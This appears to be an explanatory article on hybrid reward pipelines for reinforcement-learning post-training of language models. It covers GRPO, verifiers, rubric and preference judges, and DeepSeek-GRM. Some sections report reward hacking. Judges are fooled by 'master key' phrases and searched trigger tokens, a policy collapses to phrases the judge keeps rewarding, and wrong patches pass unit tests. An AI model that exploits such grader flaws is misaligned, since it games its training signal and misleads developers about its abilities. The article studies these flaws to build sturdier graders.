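# Hybrid Reward Pipelines in General Reinforcement Learning: Combining Verifiers, Rubrics and Preference Models

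## What a hybrid reward pipeline is

A hybrid reward pipeline trains a language model by reinforcement learning (RL), using several kinds of scoring to supply the reward. The model writes responses to prompts, a grader gives each response a numerical score, and an optimisation step changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For a mathematics problem, the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with the known one. No such program exists for a letter of condolence, or for a refusal that is firm without being rude, so developers who want a single model to handle all of these combine programs with other models that act as judges. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses the phrase "hybrid reward system" for its mixture, and the published recipes for Alibaba's Qwen3 and several DeepSeek models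 also combine different kinds of scoring.

The graders that go into such a mixture are these:

- A *verifier* is a program that checks a response by fixed rules, such as answer matching or unit tests, and usually returns 0 or 1.
- A *reference-based judge* is a language model that scores a response by comparing it with a supplied reference answer.
- A *preference model* learns from comparisons between responses and gives any new response one continuous score.
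- A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, against which a judge model scores the response.
- A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a critique, sometimes with criteria of its own, before it gives a score or a ranking.

Researchers often name a whole training method after its grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes RL from human feedback (RLHF), which in practice usually means a preference model, from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and RL with rubrics as rewards. The reason to combine them is a trade between reach and reliability. Preference models apply to almost any prompt but need preference data and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) puts it. (Each grader also has its own characteristic errors.)

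### One pass through the training loop

RL researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. It assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses to a prompt. Most recipes in this area update the policy with some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and used again in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

A step begins with sampling. The policy writes a *group* of responses to the same prompt. For R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, so 512 responses per step. A grader then gives every response a reward $r_i$, and the training code converts the rewards in each group of $G$ responses into *advantages*:

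$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The advantage measures how much better a response scored than its group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.245, so the advantages come out at +1.22, 0 and −1.22. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation. That gives 0.3, and advantages of +1, 0 and −1. With three responses the two conventions differ by 22%, with sixteen by only about 3%.)

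The final step updates the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage, the stronger the update. GRPO limits this change by clipping, which means that once a response's probability has risen above a set multiple of its old value, raising it further no longer improves the training objective. That limit varies widely, from 1.28 times the old probability in the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* to 11 times in the first RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which used a clip setting of 10. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of 0.001, while the GLM-5 team dropped it from reasoning RL to make the model improve faster.

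Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF before GRPO, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. This saves a lot of memory and compute, because the value model is typically about as large as the policy. But the training signal then depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group, which is why GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than PPO did, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

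If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its version of the formula. A grader therefore contributes to learning only when it scores responses in the same group differently.

Some recipes leave out the division. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, which gives +0.3, 0 and −0.3 for the three responses above. *GLM-5* divides by the standard deviation in reasoning RL but subtracts only the mean when it trains the model on agent tasks. The choice matters a good deal when a run uses both binary and continuous scores.

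Most of the design problems in hybrid pipelines arise because standard GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a reply has three charming sentences and a fourth that is wrong, the update applies the same advantage to all four. A developer who uses several graders therefore has to combine their scores into one advantage per response before the policy can learn from them.

### The general RL stage

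Developers run this loop late in a model's training, after pre-training on a huge body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. In many recipes, RL begins with *reasoning RL* on mathematics, code and similar problems with checkable answers. The *general RL stage* follows and covers many task types, including ones without checkable answers.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the order of the training stages. The Qwen team first fine-tuned its flagship models on long worked solutions, then ran reasoning RL on 3,995 query-verifier pairs. It fine-tuned them again so that a single model could work with or without visible reasoning, and finished with general RL on more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. These tasks included following length and format limits, holding open-ended conversations, calling tools over several turns,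 and answering from retrieved documents. GLM-5 went through supervised fine-tuning, reasoning RL, RL on agent tasks such as coding and search, and then general RL.

DeepSeek instead merged reasoning, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences into one RL stage for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it replaced that mixed stage with distillation, in which the final model learns to match the outputs of more than ten specialist models. The specialists were still trained by RL with rewards suited to their domains, so DeepSeek still had to decide how to score an essay, but earlier in the pipeline.

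Training only on checkable answers leaves out tasks such as writing, partly because of the formula. A writing prompt with no verifier cannot enter the run, and if it were given a verifier that returned 0 for every essay, all the advantages would be zero. Data selection strengthens this effect. When the Qwen team assembled the problems for its first fine-tuning stage, it used a model to remove queries that were not easily verifiable, including requests for general text generation.

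Training with a verifier can also change the policy in ways the verifier does not measure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rules for accuracy and format, and the model mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning because a correct final answer received the same reward whichever language or languages it used. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words that were in the target language, accepting slightly worse performance to make the text readable.

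The checkpoints in *DeepSeek-R1* give a rough measure of how little RL on reasoning tasks improves performance on other tasks. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, IF-Eval uses rules to check instruction following, and AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Benchmark | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Before the final RL stage | After the final RL stage |
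|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL raised mathematics scores by 15 points, barely improved instruction following, and lowered the Arena-Hard score by nearly 4 points. The final stage, which mixed reasoning prompts with general ones and added learned reward models, showed nearly the reverse pattern. R1-Zero scored 77.9 on AIME, but 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 46.6 on IF-Eval. It also skipped SFT, so the low scores can't be attributed to its reward alone.

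These figures come from successive checkpoints of one pipeline, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of two runs that differed only in the reward. The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates the improvement from the final stage, because DeepSeek used the Arena-Hard prompt format to produce the comparisons that trained its helpfulness reward model. The broad pattern still seems solid, since IF-Eval, which is scored by rules instead of a judge, moved in the same direction.

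A developer can also avoid the problem by choosing prompts to suit the grader. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL stage that uses only prompts whose answers a program can check unambiguously, so the developers didn't need to train a reward model, "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This approach works only when every task can be checked this way.

### Routing and aggregation

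Ordinary requests do not sort themselves into checkable and uncheckable. Consider an instruction to a customer-service model:

> In French, in under 150 words, decline this refund request politely, citing the right policy clause.

A program can detect French and count words. The right clause to cite depends on the company's policy and the customer's case, so a grader needs a reference answer that names the clause. The grader can then easily tell whether the reply cites it, even if the reply paraphrases the clause and leaves out its number. Politeness has no rule or reference answer, and a curt reply can share nearly all its words with a gracious one, so a person or a model has to judge it.

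A hybrid reward pipeline needs rules for routing and aggregation. *Routing* determines which reward source scores the responses to a given prompt. In the pure case, each prompt has exactly one source, such as a verifier for mathematics or a preference model for small talk. *Aggregation* combines several scores for the same response into one reward or one advantage.

The refund prompt shows what is at stake. Suppose the policy writes three replies and four graders score them (the numbers are invented):

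| Reply | French | Under 150 words | Right clause | Politeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: French, 120 words, right clause, curt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| B: French, 140 words, wrong clause, gracious | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| C: English, 95 words, right clause, gracious | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.725 |

If the pipeline routes the prompt to the politeness judge alone, reply A gets an advantage of −1.41 and the other two get +0.71 each. Training pushes the policy towards polite letters that cite the wrong clause or are in the wrong language. Routing to the two rules alone punishes C but rewards B as much as A, even though B cites the wrong clause. Routing to the reference check alone rewards C as much as A, even though C is in English. Only the average rewards A alone, giving it +1.41 and the others −0.71 each.

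A drawback of aggregation is that someone must choose the formula. The plain average counts the four demands equally. If politeness had counted double, A would have scored 0.72 and the other two 0.76 each, and the signs of all three advantages would have flipped with no change in any grader's verdict.

Published formulas make such choices openly or otherwise. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents that search the web and write research reports, is open about them. A judge model scores each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion of a rubric, the training code rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes an average weighted by importance, and the total reward is

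$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

A report with a rubric score of 0.8, perfect format, half marks for citations and full marks for search use would receive 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. A report with a perfect rubric score, perfect format, no credit for citations and full marks for search use would also receive 0.8 (0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1), so the policy update would treat the two equally.

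A single pipeline can both route prompts and aggregate rewards. *DeepSeek-V3.2* routes prompts by task type in its mixed RL stage. Reasoning and agent prompts get a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a language consistency reward, which have to be combined into one number. A generative reward model scores general prompts, using a separate rubric for each. The refund request would presumably count as general, so one judge model would assess all four demands, including the word count, which a program could check more reliably.

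*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead splits the work by criterion. Verifiers score the criteria that a program can check, a judge scores the rest, and the method combines the scores into one reward for a single GRPO loop. When every criterion is verifiable, the method reduces to ordinary RLVR. Under this design, the refund prompt would keep its word counter and language check, and the judge would score only what a program can't check.

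## The reward signals and their characteristic errors

Routing and aggregation both start from scores that some grader has produced, and every grader makes mistakes. A *false negative* is a low reward for a good response, and a *false positive* is a high reward for a bad one. For a grader that returns 0 or 1, the cost of random mistakes is easy to work out. If it rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct responses and accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong ones, a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The gap that the policy learns from shrinks from 1 to

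$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+$$

$J$ is the rate at which a grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A checker that rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.86, while a judge that rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.55. If $J$ is negative, training pushes the policy towards wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grader errors and conclude that random mistakes mostly slow learning down, while false positives that the policy can learn to trigger can ruin a training run.

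### Verifiers

A verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer by string matching, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. A verifier for code runs the program against unit tests. Answer checking takes very little computation. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from mathematics checkers without a GPU.

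The usual failure of an answer checker is to reject a right answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference answer is π/4. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected 8,000 model responses and used GPT-4o to label each one as right or wrong. (On a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.) They then ran three open-source checkers on the responses from one strong reasoning model. An answer that passed was right about 99% of the time or more. The weak point was *recall*, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts:

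| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The paper's main figure, that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers, matches only the simplest of the three checkers, which mostly compares strings. The other two reject 7% to 8%. The science results are more worrying for a general RL stage, because even the best checker rejects 42% of correct answers there. Recall also fell as the models under test got stronger, which Huang and colleagues attribute to hard problems whose answers take complicated forms.

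Many of the rejections have little to do with mathematics. Xin paired known correct answers with rewrites that provably keep their meaning, and counted how many rewrites each of four checker configurations accepted. The rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. In that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so a full stop after the answer could change the reward from 1 to 0. These rates don't measure how often the checkers reject correct answers from real models, which don't produce all of these variants equally often. On real model outputs, *TinyV* (2025) found that language differences were the most common cause of wrongful rejection, especially where the reference or the response contained ordinary words. Gupta and Joshi report from the same work that 38.5% of 226,000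 rejected responses were correct. Because this is a share of rejected responses rather than of correct ones, it can't be compared with the recall figures above.

Verifiers can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's four configurations allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Unit tests are more prone to this error, because a program only has to pass the tests that someone wrote. Gupta and Joshi summarise work in which an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

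### Reference-based judges

A reference-based judge receives the question, a reference answer and the response, and returns yes or no, which the training code converts to 1 or 0. Because it is a language model, it can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports that on VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of this kind of grading, a rule-based checker was correct 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 94.2%.

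This flexibility requires one model call per response, or 512 calls for a step the size of R1-Zero's. Huang and colleagues reduced the number by calling a small judge only when the rule-based checker had rejected an answer. Compared with rules alone, the combination raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%.

Language-model judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) counted the errors of a rule-based checker and a language-model judge on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. At least 81 of the 500 answers were therefore correct and at most 419 were wrong, so the judge accepted at least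 40% of the wrong answers.

A judge can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when a model's responses collapsed during training into phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge kept rewarding. They then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. These "master keys", as they call them, included a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."

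| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one phrase on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (the remedy) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current models. Within the Qwen family, the 72B model was fooled more often than the 7B one, at average rates of 66.8% and 12.6%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts didn't reliably help. It lowered the 72B model's rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%.

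Zhao and colleagues addressed this by training a judge on examples of the trick. They generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. The resulting judge still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement seems to come from the existing responses, though. An earlier judge, fine-tuned from the same base model on those responses alone, already had an average rate of 1.1%. Adding the fragments reduced the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%.

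A judge's errors also depend heavily on its prompt. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of junk answer on 471 problems, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time. They left the question out of their prompt for off-the-shelf judges and instructed the judge to reject nonsense, which probably explains the difference from Zhao and colleagues' result. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, the same model's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain questions. Many open-domain answers can't be judged without the question, so a general RL stage can't always leave it out.

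Later work has mostly extended the attack instead of rerunning it. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study that searched judges' own output distributions for new trigger tokens and pushed false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 pairs of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper bound; with more realistic tokens, they were 27.5% to 58% for judges built on Llama and at most 23% for those built on Qwen or Gemma. The same study fine-tuned judges to resist the tokens it had found, but a new search found others that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Zhao's near-zero rates may therefore not hold against an attacker who adapts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a milder result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which accepted 3 of 60 empty answers when used as a grader with explicit instructions to reject placeholders and incomplete answers.

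### Preference models

A preference model takes in a prompt and a response and returns one real number with no upper or lower limit. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, where an annotator has marked $y_w$ as better than $y_l$. The standard objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which converts the difference between two scores $s$ into a probability of winning:

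$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give the better response a 73% chance of winning and a loss of 0.31. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. So a score of 0 doesn't indicate a bad answer, and the loss doesn't make a 2 for a refund letter comparable with a 2 for a poem.

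The scale is arbitrary in a looser sense. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the loss, since a difference of 10 implies near-certainty. But the unit comes from the choice of $\sigma(z)$, and a model with scores ten times as large would make identical predictions under $\sigma(z/10)$. The spread also depends partly on when training stops, because once the model ranks every training pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the differences grow. Two preference models can therefore rank all responses identically while one spreads them over 1 point and the other over 10.

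The arbitrary zero and scale of a preference model's scores don't matter when it is the only grader for a prompt, because subtracting the group mean removes the zero and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Running the model also takes little compute, since it produces a score in a single pass without generating text. The main expense is collecting the comparisons, which such models need in large numbers.

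Controlling what a preference model learns from those comparisons is harder. Citing earlier studies, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that these models overfit. If annotators choose the longer response more often than not, a model that rewards length will predict their choices better, and the loss does not separate length from the substance that often comes with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result from 2026 about process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. After GRPO training against one of these models, 43% of the gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased the responses. This is indirect evidence about preference models for chat, but it shows how heavily a learned score can depend on wording.

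### Rubric judges

In the simplest kind of rubric, each criterion $j$ is a yes-or-no question with a weight $w_j$, and the judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the *explicit sum*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing the weighted sum by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. The alternative is a *holistic score*, where the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. An explicit sum lets a developer see which criterion lost the points, but if the judge handles each criterion in a separate call, 16 responses and a rubric of seven or eight items require about 120 calls per prompt instead of 16.

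Gunjal and colleagues compared the two designs in medicine and science, using about 20,000 prompts in each field. OpenAI models wrote a separate rubric for every prompt, guided by a reference answer. One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. An essential criterion is that the response recommends about 150 mEq, and an optional one covers interpreting a blood test. For the explicit sum, the researchers weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid at 0.9. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o mini as the judge.

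The holistic score gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it improved results in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because HealthBench itself scores by rubric and GPT-4o mini judged both the training and the evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was much smaller, avoids that problem.

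A smaller experiment compared sources of reward more directly, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |

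Rating against a reference answer without a rubric gave about two thirds of the best rubric's gain over the plain rating (7.8 of 12.0 points), and a rubric written without a reference did hardly better. Weighting the criteria by importance did not help in a separate comparison, where the score was 38.8% without importance labels and 37.2% with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The benefit seems to have come from specific, well-informed criteria for each prompt, since a fixed list of generic ones also did worse.

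Rubric-based rewards can be wrong in two ways. First, the judge can misapply a criterion, usually by accepting a response that doesn't meet it. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. The weak judge's false-positive rate was 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science, while its false-negative rate was lower in both fields, at 6.8% and 4.4%. Second, the rubric can leave out something important, and a more accurate judge doesn't fix that.

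*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reduces the first kind of error by splitting the scoring between verifiers and a judge, which leaves the judge less to decide. On the verifier side, a language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model never receives the target, so it can't copy the right answer into its output. On vision-language tasks with three different training mixtures, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary RLVR. These gains are modest, and they can't all be attributed to better checking because the method also changed how scores were combined. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint for each method using the same 15 benchmarks, which makes the absolute scores higher than they would be on fresh tests.

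### Two refund letters under all four signals

The refund request from the previous section asked for a polite refusal in French, in under 150 words, citing the right policy clause. Suppose the right clause is article 7.2, which excludes sale items from refunds, and the policy writes two replies (all the scores below are invented):

- Reply D has 90 words. It is courteous but plain, explains that sale items are not refundable, and cites "l'article 7, alinéa 2".
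- Reply E has 145 words, with a warm opening and neat formatting. It cites "article 7.2" but claims that the clause sets a 30-day limit.

The verifier checks that the reply is in French, has fewer than 150 words and contains the string "article 7.2". The reference-based judge compares each reply with a reference that states the clause and its content. The rubric has four criteria: the reply is in French (weight 1.0), explains the right clause correctly (1.0), is under 150 words (0.7) and acknowledges the customer's disappointment (0.3). Reply D lacks this acknowledgement.

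| Signal | Reply D | Reply E | Advantage of D | Advantage of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reference-based judge | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Preference model | 1.3 | 2.6 | −1 | +1 |
| Rubric judge, explicit sum | 0.90 | 0.67 | +1 | −1 |

Reply D is the better letter because reply E misinforms the customer. The verifier rejects D because of how it writes the clause number, and the preference model scores E higher because it is longer and more polished. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1, so all four signals produce equally strong updates, two of them in the wrong direction. The rubric judge ranks D above E only if it reads the clause carefully. If it accepts E's explanation because the article number is correct, E scores 1.00 and beats D on three of the four signals.

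## Generative reward models that write their own criteria

In the refund example, the rubric caught reply E's mistake only because someone had written a criterion about the right clause for that request. A general RL stage needs criteria for thousands of different prompts. A generative reward model can supply them by writing its own criteria each time it scores.

There are two reasons to expect this to work. First, the criteria can fit the prompt, so a response to a request for metaphors is scored on its metaphors. Second, averaging several runs of the judge should give a more accurate reward, though this takes more computation. A generative judge samples its text, so each run may produce different criteria, critiques and scores. A preference model always gives the same response the same score, so running it again doesn't help.

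Asking an ordinary model to write criteria first helps little, however. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two responses to hard chat prompts. It was right 76.1% of the time without written principles (their word for criteria) and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Google's smaller Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 64.0%. The researchers then kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to correct verdicts. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0%. This selection required knowing the right answers, apparently to the same questions, so the last two figures indicate how much good criteria could help, not how well a judge performs unaided. Liu and colleagues concluded that the judge had to learn to write better principles.

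### How DeepSeek-GRM scores responses

The result was DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University built on Gemma-2-27B. Its prompt contains the conversation, all the responses to be scored, and four general standards: following instructions, usefulness, level of detail and relevance. The judge then writes a single text in three parts:

1. *Principles*: further criteria specific to this request, usually with percentage weights.
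2. *Critique*: an analysis of the responses against those criteria.
3. *Scores*: one whole number from 1 to 10 for each response, in a fixed format that a program can extract.

In one published case, a student asks for an expansive review of behavioural neuroscience that uses analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement. It scores the two responses 8 and 9, which matches the benchmark's label that the second is better. A preference model trained from the same base scores them 0.47 and 0.32, ranking the first higher.

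The judge writes the overall score itself after its analysis, and no program computes it as a weighted sum. The method is therefore closer to the holistic score of the previous section, and nothing guarantees that the judge's number follows from the stated weights.

Liu and colleagues call this scoring *pointwise* because each response gets its own score. A *pairwise* judge only picks the better of two responses. GRPO needs a score for every response in a group to compute advantages. A group of 16 responses has 120 possible pairs, and a pairwise judge must compare many of them, or run some kind of tournament, to produce those scores.

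### Training the judge

The first training stage, *rejective fine-tuning*, teaches the format. An older DeepSeek model wrote three sets of principles, critiques and scores for each example in a preference dataset. The researchers discarded every attempt that failed to give the best response the highest score, and discarded the whole example as too easy if all three attempts succeeded. For some examples no attempt succeeded, so they also sampled once with the right answer in the prompt. With this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. This process left 186,000 critiques, which the researchers mixed with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

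The second stage is RL, with the judge in the role of the policy. It samples four judgements for each of 237,000 examples, and a rule compares the extracted scores with the known label:

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the best response has strictly the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When there is only one response to judge, the label is 0 or 1 and the score must match it. GRPO then updates the judge. Since the label is known, this is ordinary RL with a verifier, applied to a judge that will later score responses no verifier can check. But the reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict through poor criteria gets the same +1 as a well-reasoned one.

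The researchers gave the penalty for drifting from the starting model a weight of 0.08, 80 times its weight in *DeepSeek-R1*. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to collapse on a few benchmark subsets, including one for chat and one for harmlessness, and showed biases towards some other domains. Fine-tuning alone averaged 68.8% over four benchmarks, RL without the fine-tuning critiques averaged 68.7%, and the two together averaged 69.9%, so each stage added just over one percentage point.

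### Voting and the meta reward model

To use more computation, DeepSeek-GRM judges the same responses $k$ times, with the responses in a shuffled order, and adds up the scores. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in the $j$-th judgement, its final score is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Summing also makes the scores finer. A single judgement has only ten possible scores, so some of the 16 responses must tie. The sum of 32 judgements can take any whole value from 32 to 320.

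Some judgements are bad enough to distort the sum, so a second model, called a *meta reward model*, filters them out. It takes the responses and one judgement as input and returns a single number for how likely the judgement is to be right. Liu and colleagues trained it on judgements labelled by whether they had picked the best response. At scoring time, only the higher-rated half of the judgements counts toward the sum.

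A coding example from the paper illustrates both parts. The task is to write a JavaScript function for a number sequence. Response 1 contains an arithmetic error, and Response 2 is correct.

| Judgement | Response 1 (wrong) | Response 2 (correct) | Meta reward model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Sum | 20 | 27 | |

DeepSeek-GRM's first judgement attributed an error to both programs and gave them equal scores, but the other two judgements broke the tie when the scores were summed. If the meta reward model had removed the first judgement, the totals would have been 12 and 19.

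Whether voting helps depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose the better of two responses scores 0.5 points higher on average, and the difference varies between judgements with a standard deviation of 2. Under a normal approximation, a single judgement picks the better response about 60% of the time, eight pick it 76% of the time, and 32 pick it 92% of the time, because when the scores from $k$ judgements are summed, the gap grows in proportion to $k$ and the noise only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. But if the judge is biased and scores the worse response 0.5 points higher on average, voting lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 40% with one judgement to 24% with eight and 8% with 32.

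Reward benchmarks measure this kind of accuracy. They contain sets of responses, mostly pairs, in which one response is known to be the best, and the score is the percentage of sets in which the judge picks that response. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning; PPE Preference uses people's votes between chatbots; PPE Correctness uses tasks with checkable answers; and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

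| Judge (all built on Gemma-2-27B) | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run without randomness | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 votes | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
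| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with filtering | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The paper reports that voting gains 3.1 points and filtered voting gains 4.9 over a single randomly sampled judgement. A developer who wanted only one judgement would turn off random sampling, which gives a score of 69.9. Over that baseline, 32 votes gain 1.1 points and filtered voting gains 2.9.

Even from the lower starting point, voting over 32 samples instead of using one only reduces the error rate from 32.1% to 29.0%, which removes about a tenth of the mistakes. Some of the rest must be errors in the benchmarks' labels, but most are probably mistakes the judge makes consistently, which voting can't correct.

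The written principles raised the judge's average score by about 2.5 points, from 67.5 to 69.9 in one run and from 68.0 to 70.6 with eight votes. Because the gain is similar with and without voting, there is little sign here that the principles' variety makes voting more productive, as the theory suggests it should.

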